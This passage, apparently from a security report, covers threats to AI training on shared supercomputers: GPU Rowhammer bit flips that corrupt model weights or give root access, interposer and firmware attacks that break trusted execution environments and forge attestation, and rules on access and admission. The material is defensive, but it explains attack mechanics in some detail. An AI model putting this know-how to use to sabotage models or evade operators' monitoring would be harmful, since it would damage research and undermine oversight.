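An attacker who can't write to any of the team's files may still change data once a program has loaded it into memory. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program accesses rows of its own memory so often between two refreshes that it disturbs the charge in a neighbouring row and flips a bit there. That row may hold another user's data. The attacker never opens that data, so no permission check applies.

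Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to make it work on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The card refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and flipping a bit took at least 12,300 accesses to one row in that time. The memory has a built-in defence that tracks up to 16 busy rows in each section and refreshes their neighbours early. The researchers overwhelmed it by accessing more rows than it could track. After 30 hours on each of four sections, they had found a total of eight bits they could flip.

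Eight bits out of 48 GB sounds harmless, but a single flip can ruin a model if it hits the right place. A number in the common 16-bit format has one bit for its sign *s*, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*, and its value is normally

(−1)<sup>*s*</sup> × 2<sup>*e* − 15</sup> × (1 + *f*/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, *s* and *f* are 0 and *e* is 14, because 2<sup>14 − 15</sup> = 0.5. In binary, 14 is 01110. If the first of these bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768. If the last bit of the fraction flips, the weight becomes about 0.5005, which hardly matters. Most weights in a trained network are smaller than 1, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it to 1 is disastrous.

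The researchers tried four of their bit flips on five image-recognition models. The attacking program and the model took turns on the same GPU. The attacker first released memory containing a weak cell so that the model's weights would be stored there, and repeated this up to 50 times to target different weights. Two of the flips changed a weight's top exponent bit. Either one reduced the accuracy of the best model, ResNet50, from 80% to below 0.1%. The other two changed bits in the fraction and shifted accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

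This is serious sabotage, but anyone who tests the model will notice its 0.1% accuracy, and the team can reload the weights from disk. To produce a believable wrong result, an attacker would have to flip particular bits in particular weights, which is much harder with eight weak cells.

The usual defence is *error-correcting memory* (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair small errors. ECC is optional on the A6000, and it is left off on many systems because it uses memory and slows programs. Lin and colleagues found that it took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. That slowdown would add one to three days to a 30-day training run.

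### From broken models to control of the server

Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, target the GPU's *page tables* instead of a model's weights. These tables record which parts of memory each program may use. An attacker who flips the right bit in them can gain access to the rest of the GPU's memory and then to the server's main memory.

The GeForge researchers flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and gained root access to the host, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GeForge and GDDRHammer work only if the operator has switched off the IOMMU, the unit that restricts which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. GPUBreach works even with the IOMMU on, because it also exploits weaknesses in the GPU's driver software (ThaiCERT, *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System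 Compromise*, 2026).

In these attacks, a co-tenant doesn't need to share a GPU with the victim. They can attack the page tables of their own GPU, and once they have root on the node, they can alter other users' programs there. On many clusters, they could also reach files on shared storage.

Error-correcting memory was enough to stop all of these attacks until September 2026, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to concentrate memory accesses on the rows that cause bit flips. On the A6000, the number of flips per section of memory rose from two in the first study to more than 14,000. The card's error correction repairs one wrong bit in a group and detects two, but it can miss three or repair them incorrectly.

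With error correction on, the attack caused an average of one error an hour that the hardware could detect but not repair. Each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it, which can stop another user's work. The researchers also found one triple error that the hardware did not detect, and used it to gain root access. Preparing the attack took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

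Whether a cluster is at risk depends mainly on its GPUs:

| GPUs | Result so far |
|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Many flips |
| RTX 3060 | Flips in the GeForge experiments |
| A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, newer RTX workstation cards (Ada) | No flips in the GPUThor tests |
| A30, A100 | No flips found |
| H100 and its successors | Not tested in *GPUHammer* or *GPUThor* |

The A30, the A100 and the H100 use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which has a different structure from GDDR6. With 173 GiB per GPU, RIKYU almost certainly uses HBM too, so none of these attacks has worked on hardware like the imaging project's. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because some HBM corrects single errors inside the chip, which can hide flips from researchers, and the A6000 looked far safer in 2025 than it does now. A university cluster with A6000 cards is already at risk. Its operator should turn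 on both error correction and the IOMMU, and should not let strangers share those nodes.

### Crowding out other projects

A tenant can slow or stop other people's work just by using too much of a shared resource. Operators call this *resource exhaustion*. It doesn't breach any barrier between users, and it is usually accidental.

An attacker can submit many large jobs to the **scheduler** so that the imaging team's job stays in the queue. On an otherwise empty machine like RIKYU, this would cost about 11 million yen a day, because the team needs only 16 of the 400 nodes and the attacker would have to occupy 385. The attacker needs far fewer nodes on a busy machine, where other tenants already occupy most of them. Many schedulers reduce this risk by lowering the priority of projects that have recently used a lot of compute time.

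**Storage** is easier to overload. A program that creates and deletes millions of tiny files can keep a file server so busy that everyone else's jobs wait for their data. If a disk fills up, a team's next checkpoint fails to save, and the team would lose several hours of training if its run crashed soon afterwards. A storage limit for each project prevents outsiders from filling the disk, but a member of the team can still fill the team's own share.

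Heavy **network** traffic that slows one node also slows the whole training job, because GPUs that train one model have to wait for each other. If it makes one of the team's 16 nodes 20% slower at every step, a 30-day run takes 36 days and costs an extra 2.8 million yen.

Crowding out other users of shared resources is a poor way to attack one particular project, because it usually slows down hundreds of others and the scheduler's records show who ran what. An operator can limit each account's files, traffic and queued jobs without determining whether a heavy user is malicious. Two days of disruption might still be enough for a rival who only needs the team to miss a conference deadline.

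### What each defence catches

The main tool for detecting altered files is a *cryptographic hash*, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value. The team computes each file's hash when the file is known to be good, then computes it again later and compares the two. Changing a file's date, which the ByteDance statement alleges was done, does not affect the hash. At 1 GB per second per node, hashing the 2 TB of scans takes 33 minutes on one node, or about two minutes if all 16 nodes share the work.

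The list of hashes must be stored where the attacker can't edit it, such as on the hospital's own server. Alternatively, the team can digitally sign the list with a private key that never enters the cluster. An intruder who changed both the files and the list couldn't produce a valid signature for the new list.

| Defence | What it catches or prevents | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only data | Accidents, and changes by ordinary accounts | Root, and whoever maintains the data |
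| Hashes and signatures | Any change to a file after the team approved it | Errors that were already there, and changes in memory |
| Error-correcting memory | Single flipped bits | Some multiple flips, and all changes made by software |
| Logs of changes | Which account changed a file, and when | Root, if the logs are on the same machine |
| Repeating part of a run elsewhere | Faulty or altered nodes and software | Bad data or code that the team copies along |
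| Comparing checkpoints | Sudden, implausible jumps in the weights | Small changes that look like training |

Comparing hashes also only detects changes to the files a team checks. If the noise in the ByteDance case was in the T5 file, comparing its hash with the published file's would have exposed it, but if a program added the noise while loading the file, the hashes would have matched. According to the statement, the code that added the noise was in the company's own record of code changes, where a second reader could have found it. A team should therefore have someone review code changes as well as check its files.

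An intruder with root access can make the checking program report whatever they like, so the team should sometimes copy a few files to another computer and check them there. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software it is running, can also help detect an altered system.

An operator can also look for Rowhammer by tracking how many memory errors each GPU corrects and how often it replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare. A sudden rise in either may mean an attack or a failing card, and both are reasons to take the node out of service. But Lin and colleagues warn that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that triple errors that get past error correction don't cause the GPU to replace a row.

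It is hard to check a run by repeating part of it, because two runs rarely give identical weights even when nobody has tampered with either. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 changes nothing. If the program adds the two 1s first, the total is 2,050. GPUs often add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so results can differ slightly between runs, and the differences grow over thousands of steps.

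The team can switch on settings that fix the order of operations, which usually slows the work, and repeat the work with the same software on the same type and number of GPUs. The results should then match bit for bit. Without those settings, the team has to run the same stretch several times to learn how much results vary without tampering, and a careful attacker could keep the effects of any changes within that range.

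With a checkpoint every four hours, a 30-day run has 180 segments. Repeating two of them costs 153,600 yen, about 1% of the price of the run. If an attacker has altered the software on every node, repeating either segment should reveal it. If the attacker interfered with only one segment, two segments chosen at random have about a 1% chance of including it. The team should therefore repeat any segment with a strange jump in the error, and choose the others at random.

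### Telling sabotage from a bug

Suppose the imaging team resumes training on day 12 and the model's score on a fixed set of scans drops from 88% to 79%. The team should first compare the hashes. The scans, code and container match the hospital's list, but the checkpoint no longer matches the hash the job recorded when it saved the file.

How the file differs can help identify the cause. A crash during saving tends to leave a file too short, and a failing disk often makes part of it unreadable. If every number in one layer of the network has shifted by a small, plausible amount, somebody has run a program on the file. The storage log should show which account did so. The account's owner may have changed the file by accident, for example with a conversion script that saved its output in the wrong place, or someone may have stolen the owner's key. Meanwhile, the team can go back to the previous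 checkpoint and repeat four hours of work on other nodes. If the score stays at 88%, the altered file was the cause.

If every hash matches and the score drops again on different nodes, the cause is probably in the code or data that the team itself approved. For example, someone may have made the training steps ten times too large, either out of resentment or by mistyping a zero when tired. The team can find the change and reverse it, but can't tell from the files whether it was deliberate. Having a second person approve each change would help in both cases.

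If a drop happens only once and every file is intact, the cause could be a hardware fault or an intruder who changed something in memory and then removed the traces. The team can discard that segment and continue, but it may never learn which it was.

Sabotage is also rare, so even good evidence of it is weaker than it looks. Suppose sabotage affects one disappointing run in 1,000, and replacing all files with fresh copies fixes 90% of sabotaged runs and 5% of the rest, where a file was damaged or out of date. A run fixed this way then has less than a 2% chance of having been sabotaged. Under these assumptions, the colleague at ByteDance who downloaded T5 again was right not to suspect anyone. A team should start to suspect a person when the problem keeps returning after the files are replaced, or when a file changes and nobody can explain why.

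The imaging team can protect its final score more simply by keeping the test answers off the cluster. The model's predictions for a few thousand scans fit in a small file, which the hospital can score on its own computer. An intruder on the cluster could still damage the model, but could not lower its score by changing the answers or inflate it by training the model on them.

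## Encrypted computation against a compromised host or operator

The imaging team can keep its test answers at the hospital, but it has to bring the training scans to the cluster. The cluster's barriers, from file permissions to hypervisors, separate tenants from each other, but the operator controls all of them. An intruder who gains root on a node's host system, for example through Copy Fail, can therefore read the scans and weights from memory while the job runs. An administrator who has been bribed or threatened can do the same.

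A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that encrypts data in use, so that the host computer's own software and operator can't read it. Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data on a network, but neither protects data during computation, because it must be decrypted before a processor can calculate with it.

According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a TEE is supposed to keep the key to the protected memory from the hypervisor and the host's operating system, and its hardware is supposed to detect tampering with that memory. The hardware also provides *attestation*, a signed statement of what software and firmware it is running, which a remote party can check before releasing secrets to it.

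On current servers, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, called a *confidential VM*. Intel provides this through TDX and AMD through SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects single programs. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs.

### A confidential job, step by step

Suppose the imaging team uses a server with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. The team keeps its encrypted scans on shared storage, and a small key server at the hospital holds the key.

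1. The server starts a confidential VM. The processor encrypts the VM's memory and records a *measurement*, a hash of the software it loaded.
2. The GPUs start in confidential mode and set up encrypted connections with the VM.
3. The key server sends the VM a random number. The VM returns signed statements about the processor, the GPUs and the software, with the random number included.
4. The key server checks that the signatures lead back to Intel and NVIDIA, that the firmware is up to date, and that the measurement matches the software the team approved. The random number shows that the statement is new.
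5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM.
6. The VM decrypts the scans in its protected memory, encrypts them again for the trip to the GPUs, and the GPUs decrypt them and train the model.
7. The VM encrypts each checkpoint and the final weights before writing them to shared storage.

An administrator who copies the VM's memory or the stored files gets only encrypted data. But the operator can see when the job runs, how much data it reads and how large its files are. If a 980 GB file appears every four hours, an administrator who knows that training commonly stores 14 bytes per parameter can work out that the model has 70 billion parameters. The host can also observe which parts of memory a confidential VM uses. *TDXRay*, an AMD notice about research on Intel's technology, describes tools that trace this memory use in very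 small steps. AMD considers such leaks known and outside the protection it promises for SEV-SNP. It advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

The operator can also stop the job, slow it down or delete its files. It can replace a checkpoint with last week's, which would still decrypt correctly, and the team would notice only if it kept a list of hashes somewhere else.

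### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid compared the same server, with eight B200 GPUs from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, with and without protection. They work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell confidential computing and so has an interest in reporting low overhead, but they report the bad results too. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a single H100, from the older Hopper generation, while repeatedly swapping models in and out of its memory. The last row of the table shows their results.

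| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% fewer tokens per second |
| Answers from a 72-billion-parameter model, adapted software | 1 B200 | Usually about 1% fewer, 6.5% at worst |
| Long answers from a 229-billion-parameter model | 4 B200 | 1.5% fewer |
| The same | 8 B200 | About 3% fewer |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 13% longer per step |
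| The same with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 24% longer per step |
| Answers while swapping models | 1 H100 | 31–41% lower throughput |

In confidential mode, the GPU calculates about as fast as it does normally, but communication with the processor is slower. Each command from the processor to a GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. A widely used model server sent roughly 185 commands for every step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds per step and reduced its output by a third. Software can remove most of this delay by bundling the commands. Standard software also loses time because confidential mode makes the GPU wait while each token returns to the processor. Adapted software avoids this wait.

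Protection slows data loading the most. In one test, copying data to a GPU took about 15 times as long with protection, which helps explain the poor result for swapping models. The delay would matter little to a project that loads its model once, because at the measured speeds, loading the imaging model's 140 GB takes 40 seconds instead of three.

Blackwell GPUs encrypt the corrections they exchange over NVLink at every training step, which slows training in a way that software can't fix. This encryption closes a gap in Hopper's confidential mode for several GPUs, which left NVLink traffic unencrypted. If the 13% slowdown applied to the imaging project's whole run, the run would take 34 days instead of 30 and cost an extra 1.8 million yen. This is a reasonable price for protecting hospital scans, but the slowdown was measured only on GPUs inside one server, and the project needs 16 GPUs.

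### Attacks through the memory slot

In 2025, researchers showed that people who can open a server can defeat these protections cheaply with an *interposer*. This small circuit board sits between a memory module and its slot and can observe or disturb the traffic to memory.

An attacker can learn from encrypted traffic because these servers encrypt memory *deterministically*, meaning that the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. If a program writes "healthy", then "tumour", then "healthy" to one address, the attacker sees pattern A, then B, then A again. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. The newer design has weaker protection so that the encrypted area could grow from 512 MB to 1 TB.

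| Attack | Parts cost | Memory type | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | DDR4 | SGX and SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX and TDX attestation, secrets in SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | DDR5 | TDX memory and attestation, also SGX and SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. KU Leuven, where some of the attack's inventors work, warns that it leaves no trace. WireTap only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap's builders used second-hand electronics.

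TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Its main target is the key with which an Intel processor vouches for its attestation statements. To make a signature, the processor picks a new secret number *k* and uses it together with its private key *d*. With *z* for the hash of the message, *n* for a fixed public number and *r* for a value that is part of the signature, the other part is

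*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*.

Everything here except *k* and *d* is public, so anyone who learns *k* can solve for *d*. The program processes *k* a few bits at a time and looks up a precomputed value for each group. With a table of 16 values, each lookup depends on four bits. Because the encryption is deterministic, a spy can recognise which value the program fetched. The 64 lookups for a single signature would reveal all 256 bits of *k*, which is enough to solve for *d*.

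A thief with this key can sign a false statement for any computer, even one with no protection. Chuang and colleagues did this, and also presented a genuine NVIDIA statement from a GPU in another machine as if it came from their own machine. A key server that ran the checks in step 4 would have sent them the hospital's key.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different gap, which is that the processor cannot check whether encrypted memory is current. If the interposer drops a write, the processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly. The researchers used this on Intel TDX to tamper with the settings of another customer's confidential VM. Each attempt had a 50% chance of turning on the VM's debug mode, so at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. The hypervisor could then read the VM's memory, and the researchers restored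 the old settings afterwards. The attacker needs to visit the server only once, for a few minutes, and can do the rest remotely.

Chipmakers do not plan to fix this on current processors. Intel (2025) considers physical interposer attacks outside the scope of its memory encryption. It suggests an integrity setting against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop can forge attestation even with that setting on. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it can't change the encryption with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation for TEE.fail.

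Both companies published these limits before the attacks, so they didn't break a promise to their customers. But people often describe confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers.

### Attacks that need no screwdriver

Software attacks are more worrying for most projects, because a remote intruder can use them. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) broke AMD's SEV-SNP from the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that starts the computer. SEV-SNP is supposed to stop an attacker who controls these, because AMD treats both as untrusted.

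When an AMD server starts, a small security processor writes a table in memory that records who may access which part. The UEFI sets some of the rules that route traffic inside the chip. Researchers changed these rules so that the security processor's writes went somewhere else. The table stayed empty, so the hypervisor could read and change the confidential VM's memory. The researchers could also forge attestation statements.

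AMD acknowledged the flaw, but related attacks followed. *Mior* (2026) sends the security processor's traffic to a device the attacker controls, which lets the server pass its start-up checks. *SKYFALL* recovers a VM's data from traces in the processor's cache. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD planned to give server makers firmware updates against Skyfall in November 2026 and against Mior in December. An operator has to wait for the server maker to release the updates and then install them, so many servers are probably still vulnerable.

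Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD partly because Intel does not document the corresponding check, so they could not feasibly analyse it. The shorter list of such attacks on Intel is therefore weak evidence that TDX is safer.

Attestation can also fail without anyone breaking a chip. A research team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation statement to an encrypted connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. In such an attack, the hospital would check a genuine server but send its key to the compromised one.

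The key server should therefore check the computer's identity as well as the software it runs. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of individual processors that the user knows are in secure buildings. A thief could then no longer use a key from a second-hand processor. The list doesn't help if someone at the centre attacks a listed machine.

### Who is stopped

For the imaging project, the result depends mostly on whether the attacker can touch the server.

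| Attacker | Can they read the scans during the job? |
|---|---|
| Co-tenant with root on the host | Only through an unfixed flaw in the TEE |
| Remote intruder with the operator's keys | The same, but with a better chance of changing the UEFI |
| Administrator at a keyboard | The same |
| Administrator or technician at the server | Yes, with an interposer and some skill |
| State with access to the building | Yes |
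| Thief with a team member's account | Yes, if the account can log in to the confidential VM |

A TEE with current firmware is a strong defence against a co-tenant who gained root with a downloaded program, and against an intruder like the one at Fugaku, who had four days at most. Either attacker would have to find a second, much rarer flaw to get past it.

A TEE also makes it harder to coerce an administrator. A threatened administrator who could otherwise copy an official's scan with one command from home would have to enter the machine room, open a server without attracting attention and install an interposer board. The centre could require two people for every visit to the room. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded data centres are better protected against interposers.

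A foreign intelligence service can get around such rules, for example by planting the board before delivery or hiring the technician. The host country's own service may be able to order the operator to cooperate. An intelligence service could also measure the hardware's power use or radiation instead of using an interposer. IAPS expects today's AI hardware to be poorly protected against such measurements, and notes that outsiders can hardly study the hardware because the designs are secret. A project whose secrets would attract a state should not rely on a TEE in a building it doesn't trust.

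A TEE does not protect against attacks from inside the VM. A resentful team member can still ruin the model, and a malicious package can still read the scans. Attestation would confirm that the approved software was running, because the team had approved the package.

### Why supercomputers rarely use it

Cloud companies already rent out virtual machines, so offering confidential ones is a small change for them. Supercomputers usually run jobs directly on a node or in containers. To offer confidential jobs, the operator would have to make the scheduler start a virtual machine for each job, switch the GPUs to confidential mode and connect the virtual machine to shared storage. Many existing supercomputers also lack the necessary hardware.

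Slow data transfer between nodes is a bigger obstacle. On ordinary clusters, network cards read from and write to GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass through the processor's memory at both ends. In their tests, this encrypted path carried about 10 GB per second for each GPU. A node with four GPUs could therefore send about 40 GB per second, a tenth of what a RIKYU node can send. Transferring the 140 GB of weights would take 3.5 seconds instead of 0.35 seconds, and training makes a similar transfer at every step. They did not measure training across servers, but at these speeds it could easily spend most of its time waiting for data.

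The team could avoid the network by training on one protected server with eight B200 GPUs, which would have just enough memory for the 980 GB of training state. With an eighth of the GPUs and the 13% penalty, the run would take about nine months.

Confidential mode also turns off the tools that measure how long each GPU routine takes, because they could leak secrets. Supercomputer users rely on these tools to speed up their programs. A new standard called TDISP should eventually let network cards and GPUs exchange data directly inside the protected area, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid used did not yet support it.

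For now, the method works better for running the finished model than for training it. The 140 GB of weights fit on one B200, so the hospital could rent a protected server and let other hospitals send scans to it. The protection would slow the model by about 1%.

### Computing without trusting the chip

Two mathematical methods remove the need to trust a chipmaker. With *homomorphic encryption*, a computer calculates on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted result that only the key's owner can read. Even a technician with an interposer would learn nothing. But calculations typically run thousands of times slower, or worse. If training ran 1,000 times slower, the imaging project's 30 days would become 82 years.

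*Multi-party computation* divides the data among several computers. The hospital could split the value 90 into the random number 5,217 and the remainder −5,127, and send one to each of two centres. Neither centre can recover the 90 from its own number, but the two can if they cooperate. The centres can add such split values separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two of them, and a neural network needs billions of multiplications. Multi-party computation therefore needs a great deal of network traffic, though it usually takes less computing than homomorphic encryption. Both methods work well for small tasks, such as counting the patients of several hospitals who have a rare disease, but they are not practical for training a model with 70 billion parameters.

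### Checking how a project uses the machine

Public money pays for most research supercomputers, and their operators have to make sure that projects do what they were approved to do. On an ordinary cluster, staff can inspect a suspicious job. A confidential VM hides the job from them, so they can't tell whether the imaging team is analyzing scans, mining cryptocurrency or training a commercial product.

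Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list two unsolved parts of this in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*: classifying what kind of work a computer is doing and verifying claims about it. They also caution that hardware for monitoring computing could be used to spy on legitimate users.

Signals that an operator already sees, such as the amount of traffic between GPUs, can reveal crude misuse. Cryptocurrency mining needs hardly any of this traffic, whereas training one model on 64 GPUs needs a lot. But training a medical model looks much like training a commercial one. The operator could observe jobs more closely, with methods like the timing attacks that identify models, but that is the kind of spying the TEE is meant to prevent, and an intruder could take over the monitoring equipment.

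Attestation works better because the operator can check the same signed statement that the hospital checks. When the centre approves the project, a reviewer reads the team's program and records its measurement. The operator accepts confidential jobs only if their measurement matches the recorded one, and it never sees the scans or weights. The reviewer could work for an outside body if the team wants to keep its method from the centre's staff.

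This works only if the approved program can't load other code later, so the team can't start a general tool and give it a new script every day, as is usual. The team could develop its code in ordinary jobs with made-up scans and use confidential jobs only for the long final runs. A reviewer may also miss something in a large program, or may not be able to tell from the code what data it will process.

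Spot checks can cover part of that gap. The approved program could write a log of each job that only an independent auditor can decrypt. If the auditor opens the logs of 5% of jobs at random, a project that misuses 20 jobs has a 64% chance of having at least one examined. The auditor would learn something about the team's work, but the operator's staff and an intruder who had taken over their accounts would not.

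## Who may use a shared machine, and rules against foreign adversaries

Spot checks and attestation help an operator confirm that a project does what the centre approved, but somebody has to approve the project and its members first. *Admission* is the decision to give a person an account on a shared machine for specific work and a set period. Authentication happens later, at every login, and checks only that whoever is logging in has the account's key or device.

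The rules for Fugaku show how screening and authentication depend on each other. Before RIKEN issues an account, it screens the user under Japan's foreign exchange and trade law, which controls the transfer of sensitive technology. Someone who borrows an account can pass authentication without having been screened. RIKEN R-CCS's *Fugaku User Briefing* (2025) warns that sharing an account with an unauthorised person may therefore break the law. RIKEN also suspends accounts if two users register the same SSH public key.

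Several people may share the job of deciding who gets access. One checks the applicant's identity and employer, another judges whether the project deserves the computing time, and the owner of any sensitive data decides who may see it. RIKEN runs Fugaku, but a separate organisation, RIST, selects its users, according to 日本時事新聞. RIKYU serves RIKEN's own research and projects from two government programmes for AI in science, so an outside team like the imaging project would normally have to win a place in one of those programmes.

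Renting a cloud machine can require as little as an email address and a credit card. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

Admission decisions also go out of date. A student who passed every check two years ago may now work for a rival group, so accounts should expire unless the project leader renews them.

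### Foreign adversaries and countries of concern

A *foreign adversary* is a state, or a group working for it, that the host country treats as hostile. Countries differ on who that is. The operator of the Tianjin supercomputer, for example, would probably name the United States first.

In US rules, a "foreign adversary" is a foreign government or person on an official list. The Secretary of Commerce lists them for a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct that significantly harms US national security or the safety of Americans. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* listed China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The secretary draws on intelligence assessments and national strategies, and can change the list immediately without asking for public comment.

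This list applies only to a 2019 executive order and the rules under it, which concern supply chains and not who may use a supercomputer. The order responded to the threat from information technology made or supplied by companies under an adversary's control (Federal Register, 2024). The rules could stop an American centre from buying a Chinese network switch, but they don't govern whether it may admit a Chinese student.

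Two other American rules are closer to the imaging project's situation, and both use the term *country of concern*. The Justice Department's data rule, in force since April 2025, applies the term to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It prohibits or restricts certain deals that would give these countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. For health data, the rule applies to collections covering more than 10,000 people, even if the data is anonymised or encrypted. It would therefore cover the imaging project's scans if the hospital were American and the scans came from more than 10,000 patients.

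Since April 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, has barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access databases. These databases hold data such as patients' genomes.

Under American *export controls*, which are older, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as an export to the person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Research that the team intends to publish is mostly exempt.

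| US rule | What it restricts | What matters about a person or company |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's adversary list | Technology from certain suppliers | Who owns or controls the supplier |
| Justice Department's data rule | Deals involving large sets of sensitive data | Residence, employer and ownership |
| NIH's data limits | Access to NIH's controlled databases | Where the institution is |
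| Export controls | Controlled technology | Citizenship or permanent residence |

Suppose a Chinese citizen is a doctoral student at a university in Boston. The Justice Department's rule does not normally treat her as tied to China, because she lives and works in the United States, and NIH's limits don't affect her university. Both would apply to a French scientist at a university in Shanghai. Of these four rules, only export controls would treat the student differently because of her citizenship. So an American operator that rejects every Chinese applicant "because of the foreign adversary rules" misunderstands them.

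### How national programmes admit projects

The planned US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has the best-documented admission system designed for AI research. Under the NAIRR Task Force's 2023 plan, its main users would be based in the United States and work or study at American universities, non-profit organisations, public bodies or small companies with certain federal grants. They would not need to be American citizens.

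The checks grow with the size of the request. For about $1,000 worth of computing, an applicant would fill in a simple form, and staff would answer within two weeks. Larger requests would go to expert panels that meet every three months. Federal agencies could also give computing time directly to researchers they fund.

This makes sense for rationing computing time but less sense for security. At RIKYU's prices, $1,000 buys about 500 GPU-hours, and an attacker with a working kernel exploit needs only a few minutes, so a small account is as good a starting point as a large one. The operator should therefore check identities as carefully for small requests as for large ones. The same applies to a proposed option to sell computing time to people who wouldn't otherwise be eligible.

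The plan divides the resource into two zones. *NAIRR-Open* puts ease of use first and would suit a university class. *NAIRR-Secure* consists of closed environments, monitored by a specialised provider, for legally protected data such as health records. Users of either zone would have to complete annual training on privacy and civil rights.

The plan also includes a public register of projects, listing the members' names and employers, the data they use and their research questions. This would help outsiders notice a project that should not be there, but it would also show spies which projects hold interesting data and whose accounts to steal. For projects in the secure zone, the operator could publish the purpose and the responsible institution but leave out the names of junior members.

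The National Science Foundation began a NAIRR pilot in January 2024, with NIH and the Energy Department leading its secure part. In 2025 the foundation invited proposals for a permanent operations centre.

President Trump launched the **Genesis Mission** by executive order in November 2025 and told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models in one platform. The order calls for strict access and cybersecurity rules for partners outside the government, who must also comply with secrecy, privacy and export laws. The department's laboratories already review foreign citizens individually before giving them access.

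Britain's **AI Research Resource**, which includes Dawn and Isambard-AI, serves researchers and companies based in the country. UKRI, the national research funder, runs the application rounds. The FRIDGE project shows how a secure environment for sensitive data can use part of such a machine. Britain also limits some research by nationality, but through the visa system. Many foreign researchers need a certificate from the ATAS scheme before they can work on certain advanced technologies, though citizens of EU countries, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt.

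**EuroHPC**, a joint body of the EU and other European countries, distributes time on supercomputers across Europe. It admits organisations in EU countries and in countries that have joined certain EU programmes. Outside experts review the larger scientific requests. The centre that hosts each machine creates the accounts, so identity checks can differ between machines.

None of these programmes can check every applicant from scratch, so they rely on universities to know their own staff and students. If a university forgets to report a departure, the former member keeps access to a national machine.

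### What sensitive work requires

American agencies often require projects with sensitive data to follow *NIST SP 800-171*, a standard for organisations outside the government that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The 2024 version has 97 requirements, including rules on access rights, logs, training and incident response. One requires organisations to screen people before giving them access. Since January 2025, NIH has required researchers who receive its controlled genomic data to confirm that they keep it on systems that meet this standard.

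The standard is designed to keep information confidential and doesn't cover whether a project's results are correct, which is an important gap for research. Many of its 97 requirements also make sabotage harder, but a centre could meet all of them without noticing that someone had altered a checkpoint.

It also suits an office network better than a supercomputer. Scanning every file for malicious software is easy on a laptop but can overload a file system that holds billions of files. NIST's 2025 draft of *SP 800-234* addresses this problem. It starts from NIST's standard controls for moderately sensitive systems and adds advice for clusters to 60 of them. A data owner who demands SP 800-171 from a supercomputing centre can use SP 800-234 to judge whether the centre has applied its controls sensibly.

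Neither document says which nationalities a centre may admit. That depends on the law, the data owner's conditions and the centre's own policy.

### The case for limits by nationality or employer

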